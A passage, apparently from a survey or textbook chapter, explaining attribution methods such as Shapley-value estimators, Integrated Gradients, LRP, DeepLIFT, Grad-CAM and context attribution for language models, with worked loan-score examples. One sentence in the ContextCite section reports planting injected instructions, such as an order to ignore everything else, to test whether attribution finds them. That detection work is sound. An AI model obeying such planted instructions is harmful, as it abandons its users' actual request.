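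An interaction index measures the joint effect directly. The Shapley interaction index for features i and j, in the form that *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives, is

φᵢⱼ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

The bracket is the effect of adding both features minus the sum of their separate effects. It is 30 − 55 − 50 + 60 = −15 for the first lender and −35 for the other. For the first lender, an analyst can then report −5 for income, −10 for debt and −15 for their combination. These still add up to −30, and the analyst doesn't have to divide the combination's effect between income and debt.

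*TN-SHAP-G* describes a positive index as a sign that features complement each other and a negative one as a sign of redundancy. That interpretation fits features that raise the output but can mislead for features that lower it. For example, low income and high debt both lower the score, and their index is negative because they reinforce each other.

Even the size and sign together can be ambiguous. In an example adapted from Oh, a model predicts an alarm from two sensors, A and B, each of which reads high half the time. The table gives the expected output when the analyst knows neither reading, one or both.

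| Rule and readings | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either is high; both are high | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm only if both are high; A is high, B is low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In both rows, A adds 0.25 on its own and nothing once B is known. Its Shapley value is 0.125 and the interaction index is −0.25. But B has already set off the alarm in the upper row and has ruled it out in the lower row. Oh found that a rule based only on first-order values and interaction indices never distinguished the two mechanisms. A rule that also used the effect of the remaining features identified each correctly about three-quarters of the time.

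Interactions also multiply quickly. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, far too many to show anyone without selection.

### Why exact Shapley values are expensive

The Shapley formula needs the model's output for every subset of the features, and d features have 2ᵈ subsets. At a tenth of a second per query, 20 features take about 29 hours and 30 features more than three years. Averaging over 100 reference cases multiplies these times by roughly 100. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that is exact for every model is very unlikely to exist. Practical methods either sample some of the subsets or use known structure in the model.

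**Permutation sampling** draws random orders of the features. For each order, it starts from the reference input, adds the features one by one and records each change. One order takes d + 1 queries and gives an estimate for every feature. The changes within an order always add up to the full difference, so completeness holds however few orders the analyst draws, but the individual attributions are less reliable. If seven of ten random orders put income before debt, the loan estimates would be −9.5 for income and −20.5 for debt, instead of −12.5 and −17.5. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

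**KernelSHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, keeps LIME's linear fit but replaces the closeness weights with

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights, a fit to all the subsets has the Shapley values as its coefficients. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the fitted model must match the output exactly at both. In the loan example, it has to start at 60 and end at 30. The two remaining subsets have equal weight and suggest −5 for income and −10 for debt, which together fall 15 points short. The best fit divides the shortfall equally, giving −12.5 and −17.5 again.

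LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives equally high weight to nearly empty and nearly full sets of features. With ten features, a set of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. In practice, KernelSHAP fits its linear model to a sample of subsets. Every query then contributes to the estimate for every feature, but two runs can give different estimates.

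Most good implementations sample each subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. The loan scores show why this works. The two Shapley values add up to 30 − 60 = −30, and income's value minus debt's is 55 − 50 = 5. These two equations determine both values, and each uses only the difference between a subset's score and its complement's. The other lender's two scores for a single problem are both 10 points higher, so the differences are unchanged and the Shapley values are the same.

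*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that Shapley values depend only on such differences, for any number of features. Sampling in pairs lets the fit separate this information from everything that cancels out. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a larger model with an extra term for every pair of features, so there is no need to fit those terms.

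**TreeSHAP** is exact and fast, but works only for models built from decision trees and needs access to the trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Each leaf depends only on the features tested on the way to it, so the algorithm can use the tree's structure to work out every subset's effect without listing the subsets. The running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that product is 230,400, regardless of the number of columns in the data.

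Newer versions are faster still. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Yu, 2026) replaces part of the calculation with a numerical integral that needs only eight points in practice. In 12 benchmarks on an ordinary processor, this made Shapley values 1.06 to 10.59 times faster to compute and pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times faster. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that Yu's method works with only one value function, which fills in absent features using the proportions of training cases that took each branch. Computing the marginal value requires a different version.

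### The best estimators of 2025 and 2026

For models without a convenient structure, recent estimators replace KernelSHAP's linear fit with a more flexible stand-in, which they train on the sampled subsets. They then calculate the stand-in's Shapley values exactly. RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), uses decision trees as the stand-in, then estimates a correction for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, uses trees only to find the most important interactions, then fits those by regression, leaving out every term that would cancel.

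Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight models, using about 100 queries per feature. The table gives the mean squared error of four of the estimators on three of the models, and their average rank across all eight models. LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that samples subsets better.

| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 features | Health survey, 79 features | Crime rates, 101 features | Average rank |
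|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.0035 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.00062 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.00024 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000058 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP's advantage is largest for models with many features. It needs more than about ten queries per feature to find interactions. One competitor beat OddSHAP on some of the tree-based models by assuming that no five features interact. That assumption made the competitor much worse on neural networks, where large interactions matter.

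Unlike these methods, which choose their subsets without regard to the outputs they get, ShapleyOG uses earlier outputs to choose what to query next. It fits a statistical model with uncertainty estimates to the outputs so far, then queries the pair of subsets predicted to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 15 explanation tasks with 13 to 111 features. Across the 14 tasks that allowed every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries, it had the lowest average error at each budget, and it sometimes needed only about half as many queries as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Other methods did better on a few tasks with 20 features or fewer.

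With 8,192 queries and many features, ShapleyOG spends about a quarter of an hour calculating which queries to make. Rundel and colleagues found that this extra time is worthwhile when each query takes at least a tenth of a second. When a query takes only a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner.

For interactions, the strongest results come from ProxySHAP, which Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) present in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It also trains trees on the sampled subsets, then computes the trees' interactions exactly and can add a correction. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than the previous best methods with both few and many queries. Many of the explained models were tree-based, which could favour a method that uses trees, but the advantage remained for neural networks. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction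 mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, it can add more noise than it removes unless the number of queries is very large.

Each of these errors measures how far an estimate is from the exact Shapley values for whichever value function the analyst chose. An estimator with no error would still give −12.5 and −17.5 for both lenders.

### Choosing a method

The table shows how long one explanation takes for a model with 20 features and one reference input, at a tenth of a second per query.

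| Method | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 21 | 2 seconds |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | about 1,900 | 3 minutes |
| KernelSHAP, 100 queries per feature | 2,000 | 3 minutes |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 5,000 | 8 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 29 hours |

Occlusion suits a person who can change one input. A loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off her debt would be enough needs the score of 55, which occlusion computes as a step toward its attribution. The −17.5 from a Shapley calculation could mislead her. Occlusion is also a sensible first method to try on an image, provided the analyst tries more than one patch size. It is a poor choice for dividing a total among features, or for features that may substitute for each other.

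Shapley values are appropriate when the attributions must add up to a total, for example when an auditor must account for the whole gap between two scores. TreeSHAP is the obvious choice if the model consists of trees and the analyst has access to its internals. Otherwise, exact calculation is feasible for a dozen or so features and a fast model. For more features or a slower model, KernelSHAP with paired sampling is a reasonable default, OddSHAP is better if the analyst can make many queries, and ShapleyOG is better if each query is slow.

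LIME is most useful for finding a short list of words or image regions to investigate, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Its exact numbers are less reliable. An analyst who uses it should report the kernel width and the error of the fit, and check whether the list stays much the same when the width changes.

If only two or three features affect the output, it may be better to report the scores for each combination of features than to calculate attributions. In the loan example, this takes four queries, and the four scores fit in a small table. They show the applicant how each change would affect the score, without anyone having to decide how to divide the 15 points.

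## Following gradients back to the input and drawing heat maps

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values need only a model's outputs. An analyst who can also run calculations inside a neural network can use gradients, which a single backward pass computes for every feature. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that adding the pixels of a 100 by 100 image in a single order for a Shapley estimate takes 10,000 queries.

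### What a gradient measures

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. If the gradient is −20, raising the feature by 0.01 lowers the output by about 0.2. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter affects the error. Continuing the calculation back to the input gives a gradient for every feature. The method doesn't work for decision trees, because their output changes in jumps and is flat in between.

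In the loan example, let a and b take any value from 0 to 1, so that a = 0.5 means an income halfway between normal and low. The gradients of the score F are

∂F/∂a = −5 − 15b and ∂F/∂b = −10 − 15a

For the refused applicant, where a = b = 1, the gradient values are −20 and −25. Occlusion gave the same numbers because the score follows a straight line when only one feature changes. With either method, the two values add up to −45 and count the joint penalty twice.

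Gradients fail where the output has levelled off, a condition called saturation. Take the lender that deducts 30 points for low income, high debt or both:

score = 60 − 30 × min(a + b, 1)

For an applicant with both problems, a + b is 2, well past the point where the deduction stops growing. A tiny change in either feature leaves the score at 30, so both gradients are zero, even though these two features lowered the applicant's score by 30 points. Confident classifiers saturate too. In the earlier fraud model, two warning signs raised the probability from 50% to 99.8%, but the gradient at that point attributes less than one percentage point to each sign.

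### Multiplying by the input and averaging out noise

**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient by the feature's distance from its baseline value. For a linear model, this gives each feature's exact contribution. People often multiply by the raw input value instead, which amounts to choosing a baseline of zero, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) notes. In the loan example each distance is 1, so the results are still −20 and −25.

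Gradient times input can also be badly wrong near a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a neuron that outputs zero until its input passes 10, then outputs the excess. At an input of 9.9, gradient times input gives 0. At 10.1, the neuron outputs 0.1, but gradient times input assigns the input 10.1, about a hundred times the output.

**SmoothGrad** deals with a different problem, the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed one pixel's gradient while changing a photograph so slightly that no person could see the difference. The network's classification stayed correct throughout, but the gradient fluctuated sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat this with fresh noise and average the maps:

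smoothed map = (1/n) × Σ gradient at (x + noise)

They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. For 200 randomly chosen images, they judged the smoothed maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

They made that judgement by eye and acknowledge that the speckles might reflect how the network works. Averaging doesn't fix the arithmetic either. In the loan example, the noise cancels out and SmoothGrad gives −20 and −25 again. For the saturated lender, it still gives zero unless the noise is large enough to reach the region where the score changes.

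### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by measuring gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. In practice, the analyst picks evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two inputs and computes the gradient at each. The analyst then averages the gradients for each feature and multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two inputs.

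On the line from the reference applicant to the refused one, a and b both equal α. The gradient for income runs from −5 to −20 and averages −12.5. The gradient for debt runs from −10 to −25 and averages −17.5. The two averages add up to −30, as completeness requires. Completeness holds because the gradients divide the change in output at each small step among the features, and these changes add up to the whole difference.

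For the saturated lender, both gradients are −30 over the first half of the line and zero over the second half. Each feature therefore gets −15, whereas the plain gradient gave it zero.

With too few points, the sum does not match its target. The table uses Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, which takes the gradient at the end of each step.

| Steps | Income | Debt | Total (exact: −30) |
|---|---|---|---|
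| 1 | −20 | −25 | −45 |
| 2 | −16.25 | −21.25 | −37.5 |
| 10 | −13.25 | −18.25 | −31.5 |
| 20 | −12.875 | −17.875 | −30.75 |
| 300 | −12.525 | −17.525 | −30.05 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of its target, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total every time and add steps if it is off.

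They also used the method to find a design fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. The network did not fully combine information about atoms and their bonds, so it could not distinguish those atoms.

### When Integrated Gradients matches Shapley values

For the loan applicant, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the Shapley values. The joint penalty is 15ab, and as a and b rise together, each contributes equally to the growth of their product, so each gets half the penalty, as in the Shapley calculation. The two methods agree for any formula that is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed.

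Replacing 15ab with 15ab² leaves the scores in all four rows of the original table unchanged. The Shapley values also stay the same, because they depend only on those four scores. The Integrated Gradients attributions change to −10 for income and −20 for debt, because squaring b gives debt two-thirds of the joint penalty instead of half. This shift reflects a real difference between the two formulas if income and debt vary continuously, but if every real applicant has a and b equal to 0 or 1, it comes entirely from the model's behaviour on applicants who don't exist.

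A Shapley calculation moves from the baseline to the input one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients changes all the features together along a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Economists had used the Integrated Gradients calculation since the 1970s, under the name Aumann–Shapley, to divide a project's cost among the people it serves.

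### Passing the output back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT start with a quantity at the output and divide it among the neurons of the layer before, repeating this until they reach the input. A small network can show how. For applicants with a and b equal to 0 or 1, it computes the points that the original lender deducts:

deduction = 5a + 10b + 15h, where h = max(0, a + b − 1)

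The neuron h is 1 only when both conditions hold, so the refused applicant loses 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 points.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** conserves the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the quantity "relevance" and require its total to be the same in every layer. Their basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each earlier neuron fed into it:

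R(i ← k) = R(k) × zᵢₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ

where zᵢₖ is the amount that neuron i passes to neuron k. Here income receives 5 points of relevance directly, debt receives 10, and h receives 15 to pass on. Income and debt each fed 1 into h, so each gets 7.5 of those points. The totals are 12.5 and 17.5.

But h also contains the constant −1. If the analyst treats that constant as another input, the rule gives 15 to income, 15 to debt and −15 to the constant. The totals are then 20 for income and 25 for debt, the same sizes as gradient times input. Both divisions conserve the 30 points. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this freedom and define their method as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy. They also note that conservation alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation.

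**DeepLIFT**, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, assigns contributions that add up to the output's difference from its value on a reference input, or baseline. It runs the network on the baseline and on the actual input, records how much each neuron's value changed, and divides the change in the output among the preceding neurons according to their changes. In the example, the sum inside h rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while h rises by 1, from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule therefore counts each unit of change in the sum as half a unit of change in h. Income and debt each raised the sum by 1, so each gets half of h's 15 points, which again brings their totals to 12.5 and 17.5.

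DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass and handles saturation, since it compares whole changes instead of tiny ones. However, its answer can depend on how the network arranges its arithmetic. For example, a lender penalises any debt above the sum of a fixed allowance of 1 and the applicant's savings. An applicant has debt of 3 and savings of 1. One network subtracts both the allowance and the savings from the debt, then replaces any negative result with zero. Another subtracts the allowance, replaces a negative result with zero, then subtracts the savings and again replaces a negative result with zero. Both networks always compute the same penalty, which is 1 for this applicant.

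| Method | Network | Debt | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | First | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | Second | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Either | 1.5 | −0.5 |

This adapts an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, who show that layer-wise relevance propagation has the same weakness.

Shrikumar and colleagues also found the Rescale rule misleading for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Like Integrated Gradients, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller input. Their second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative changes separately and gives each input half the credit, which matches the Shapley values.

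### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) follows gradients back through the network but stops before the pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers showing where in the image its pattern appears. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because that layer has the most meaningful patterns and still keeps the information about position that later layers lose.

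The method has four steps:

1. Choose a class, such as "cat", and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every number in every channel of that layer.
2. Average the gradients within each channel. This average is the channel's weight.
3. At each position in the grid, multiply each channel's value by its weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative totals with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

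Suppose a channel that responds to ears has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to wheels has a weight of −0.2. A position with values of 4 for ears and 3 for wheels gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A position with 0 for ears and 5 for wheels gets −1, which the method sets to zero, so the map shows evidence for a cat but not evidence against one.

The map is coarse because it is computed from a coarse grid. In two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 positions. Enlarging the map to fit an image of 224 by 224 pixels makes each position cover 16 by 16 pixels and produces the smooth edges in the final picture. Such a map can show that the cat mattered, but it lacks the detail to show whether the cat's stripes did.

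Grad-CAM separates classes well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, its "cat" map covers the cat and its "dog" map covers the dog. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produces much finer detail. However, Selvaraju and colleagues show that its maps for the two animals are nearly identical. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that Guided Backpropagation recovers the input image and doesn't reflect the network's decision.

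A Grad-CAM map doesn't satisfy completeness, so a position that is twice as bright hasn't necessarily contributed twice as much to the score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. Comparing Grad-CAM with a pixel-level method also mixes up the effect of the method with the effect of the layer. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) therefore compares all its methods at the same layers.

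### From numbers to a picture

A colour photograph has red, green and blue values at each pixel, so a pixel-level method produces three attributions per pixel. The analyst usually combines them into one number, then decides how to map it to a colour. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) warns that a naive visualization may not represent the attributions faithfully.

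**Signed or absolute values.** A signed map shows evidence for a class in one colour and evidence against it in another. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* scales its attributions to between −1 and 1 and shows positive values in red and negative ones in blue. An absolute map shows only the size of each attribution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) includes both kinds of map.

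Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer gradient maps for ordinary photographs. A ball can have negative gradients when it is darker than its background and positive ones when it is lighter, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. But dropping the sign can also remove information. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, the edges of the lesions received positive attributions and the insides negative ones, whereas an absolute map would have shown solid bright spots. They concluded from the signs that the network focused on the boundary.

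**Colour scale and clipping.** A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest. If the scale runs up to the largest value, almost the whole map can turn black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 1% of pixels the same colour. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) describes heat maps with a chosen minimum and maximum, contour lines that start at a chosen value, and masks that show only the areas above a threshold. *FM-G-CAM* (2023) prefers the viridis palette to the popular rainbow-like jet, whose many colours it describes as confusing.

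These settings can make the same attributions look concentrated in a few places or spread across the image. Suppose eight regions of an image together raise a class score by 100 points. The last three columns show how bright each region appears.

| Number of regions | Attribution of each | Scale from 0 to 40 | Capped at 10 | Hidden below 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 12 | 30% | 100% | 0% |
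| 2 | 10 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 15% | 60% | 0% |

With the full scale, one region stands out against a dim background. With the cap, half the regions look equally important and the rest look only slightly less important. With the threshold, the prediction seems to depend on one region alone, and the picture leaves out 60 of the 100 points.

Scaling each map's colours to its own maximum makes a map whose largest attribution is 0.4 points look as intense as one whose largest is 40. Anyone who compares maps should use one scale for all of them and print the values beside the colours.

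Blurring a map makes it easier to look at but mixes neighbouring values. If one pixel has an attribution of +50 and the next has −45, averaging them gives each +2.5, which almost erases two strong opposing effects. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which usually makes the map sharper. Smilkov and colleagues caution that this sharpness may come from the image itself, because a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none there.

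### Pixels, regions or shapes

The heat map also depends on what counts as a feature. Square patches or automatically grouped regions may cut through an object or join two. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, September 2026) instead divides the image into connected light and dark shapes, some nested inside others. It estimates a Shapley value for each shape with KernelSHAP, replacing absent shapes with mid-grey.

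MorphoSHAP labels each shape by size and form, so along with a heat map it can produce a sentence stating, for example, that a large elongated structure and a small circular one mainly support the prediction. In a test on photographs of traffic signs, the system found and correctly named the sign's shape in 74% of cases. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect the method to work less well when a model relies on fine texture.

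They tested it with 43 participants (42 according to the appendix) on 150 photographs. In the first task, participants saw a heat map and only the part of the photograph it marked as most important, then chose the object from four options or answered "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. In the second task, they saw the whole photograph with four heat maps and picked the one or two that best explained the prediction.

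| Method | Object identified | Chosen as best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not given |

ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP are Shapley methods that divide an image into nested regions. Participants clearly preferred MorphoSHAP's maps, but they identified slightly more objects with Grad-CAM. Prabhakaran and colleagues also emphasise that people decided fastest with MorphoSHAP, in a median of 6.78 seconds, but their analysis found no statistically significant difference in time between the methods. The first task measures whether a person can recognise an object from a fragment, so a fragment showing a dog's face would do well even if the model had relied on the grass.

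### The horse photographs with a source tag

Heat maps have exposed models that gave right answers for bad reasons. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses accurately.

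Layer-wise relevance propagation produced a heat map that highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, whereas the one for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which researchers using the collection had long overlooked.

The heat map suggested that the older classifier relied on the tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the older classifier much less confident that they showed horses but barely affected the deep network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

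The deep network's good result doesn't mean that deep networks in general ignore the tag. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), the heat map for another deep network trained on the same collection assigned high relevance to the tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports the same problem in a network trained to pick out horses as unusual among other pictures. That network also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences.

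Looking at heat maps one by one can miss such a cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, then ran a program that groups similar maps together. For the horse photographs, the program found four patterns in the older classifier's maps: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the source tag in upright pictures, and the source tag in wide pictures. For the deep network, it revealed a fault that the manual inspection had missed. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make each picture square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

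## Tracing a language model's answer to its prompt

The models explained so far turn an input into a single score or class. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(answer | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

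A language model produces a 200-token answer through 200 predictions, each made from an input one token longer than the last. An analyst can ask which inputs led to one of these predictions or to the whole answer. The analyst also has to decide whether to count the model's own earlier words among the inputs that mattered, since they become part of the input for later predictions.

### Five choices behind an attribution

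Giang Nguyen argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution for generated text has no clear meaning until the analyst has made five choices. Nguyen calls the set of choices a contract:

- **The score:** the number to explain, such as the log-probability of a token.
- **What stays fixed:** anything that the model still receives at its actual value but that can't receive credit.
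- **The output:** one token, a sentence or the whole answer.
- **The generation process:** most models write from left to right, but diffusion language models start from a masked text and fill it in over several rounds.
- **The eligible features:** the parts of the input that can receive credit.

Suppose a model has to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, the credit concentrates on "black". A third option is to trace the whole French sentence back to the prompt. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to produce all three attribution maps from the same model, prompt and answer.

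Nguyen measured how much credit a model's own words receive in practice by running a small open model on 120 factual questions and explaining each token of its answers. Every earlier token, in the prompt or the answer, could receive credit.

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat template | 36% |
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

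The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, and the chat template is the formatting that separates messages. Much of the template's share went to the start-of-text marker, which has no content.

The model wrote its earlier words in response to the question, so part of the question's influence reaches the later tokens through them. This table therefore doesn't show that the question mattered less than the model's own words. Nguyen calls drawing that conclusion the self-attribution fallacy. When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed and made only the prompt eligible, the ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed. Its correlation with the first ranking was 0.63, and nearly half of the top five tokens were different.

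The mistake can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and a map attributes it mostly to the preceding words of the summary. The developer may conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error and change how the model generates text. A map restricted to the document might have highlighted a sentence that the model misread.

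The fixed part can also include decisions inside the model. Nguyen's test model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, the model may switch to different sub-networks, causing jumps that gradients miss. With 200 steps, the attributions missed their required total by a median of 47%. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced this to 17%. The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in order of attribution worked better than deleting them in random order for 91% of the explained tokens.

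All these figures come from answers of at most 16 tokens. In a longer answer, the model's own words make up more of the input, so the shares could be quite different.

### Removing passages and scoring the same answer

People often give a language model documents along with a question, or a search system adds them automatically. Context attribution asks which parts of this material led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, defined the task and proposed a method that closely resembles LIME:

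1. Split the context into passages, usually single sentences.
2. Make altered copies of the context, each with a random set of passages removed.
3. For each copy, compute the probability that the model would have written the original answer.
4. Convert these probabilities to log-odds. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds have no limits, so a linear model fits them better.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which passages are present, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attributions.

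The model doesn't write a new answer in the third step, because a new answer might use different words and leave the analyst with two texts to compare instead of one number.

The penalty reduces the number of queries. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 queries, plus one for the full context. ContextCite used 32, because only two sentences had much effect. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fit well.

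Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models. They removed the highest-scoring passages and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on gradients, attention weights and similarity of meaning. They also planted malicious instructions in the context, such as an order to ignore everything else. When the attack changed the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

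To explain one sentence of an answer, the method leaves the earlier sentences in place, which can hide a passage's influence. Suppose an answer begins "The report was written in Oslo" and continues "Oslo is the capital of Norway". The context passage that mentions Oslo led to both sentences. But when the analyst removes that passage to explain the second sentence, the first sentence still contains "Oslo", so the passage scores close to zero.

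*Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this problem in conversations between a user, a model and its software tools. It traces a message to the earlier messages that influenced it, then does the same for each of those. This method recovered chains of influence both with ContextCite and with scores based on attention weights.

### Cheaper methods

The amount of computation needed for context attribution depends on how many times the model has to process the context. *Tokengeist* used 64 passes for each ContextCite explanation, which is a lot for a long conversation that needs many explanations.

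*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the simplest method, leave-one-out, which removes each passage in turn, as occlusion does. It stores calculations to avoid repeating them, scores large blocks of text before scoring the passages within the important ones, and can use a smaller model in place of the one being explained. An analyst can combine these shortcuts.

Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each set of passages to test based on earlier results instead of at random. Their method used up to 30% fewer queries than existing methods and produced attributions at least as good. It needs only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it also works on a model available only through a company's online service, if the service returns those probabilities.

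*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) showed that the number of model evaluations need not grow with the length of the prompt. The method estimates every leave-one-out value at once. It treats removal as gradual by giving each passage i a weight wᵢ that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and φ(w) is the log-probability of the original answer at those weights. The effect of removing one passage is then a Taylor series, the sum of a linear term, a quadratic term and so on.

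One backward pass gives the linear term for every passage. That term alone is an ordinary gradient, which fails when the output has levelled off. To estimate the other terms, the algorithm changes all the weights together in a random direction and measures how the gradient changes. Each direction gives a rough estimate for every passage, and averaging over several directions makes the estimates more precise. The algorithm then directly evaluates the few passages whose estimates are likely to be worst.

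For an error of about ε, the number of evaluations is proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

For ε = 0.01, this is about 215 times a constant, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm using the same kind of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor. The accuracy guarantee requires the model to be "stable", meaning that the higher terms of the series shrink quickly enough. Each evaluation takes longer than an ordinary reading of the prompt and requires access to the model's internals.

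Liaw and colleagues ran their experiment on a model with about a billion parameters, using a prompt of 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. The terms shrank as the theory requires over the four orders they measured, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that removing each passage in turn may be faster when there are only 12. The experiment does not yet establish that large models with long prompts are stable enough.

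### When two passages state the same fact

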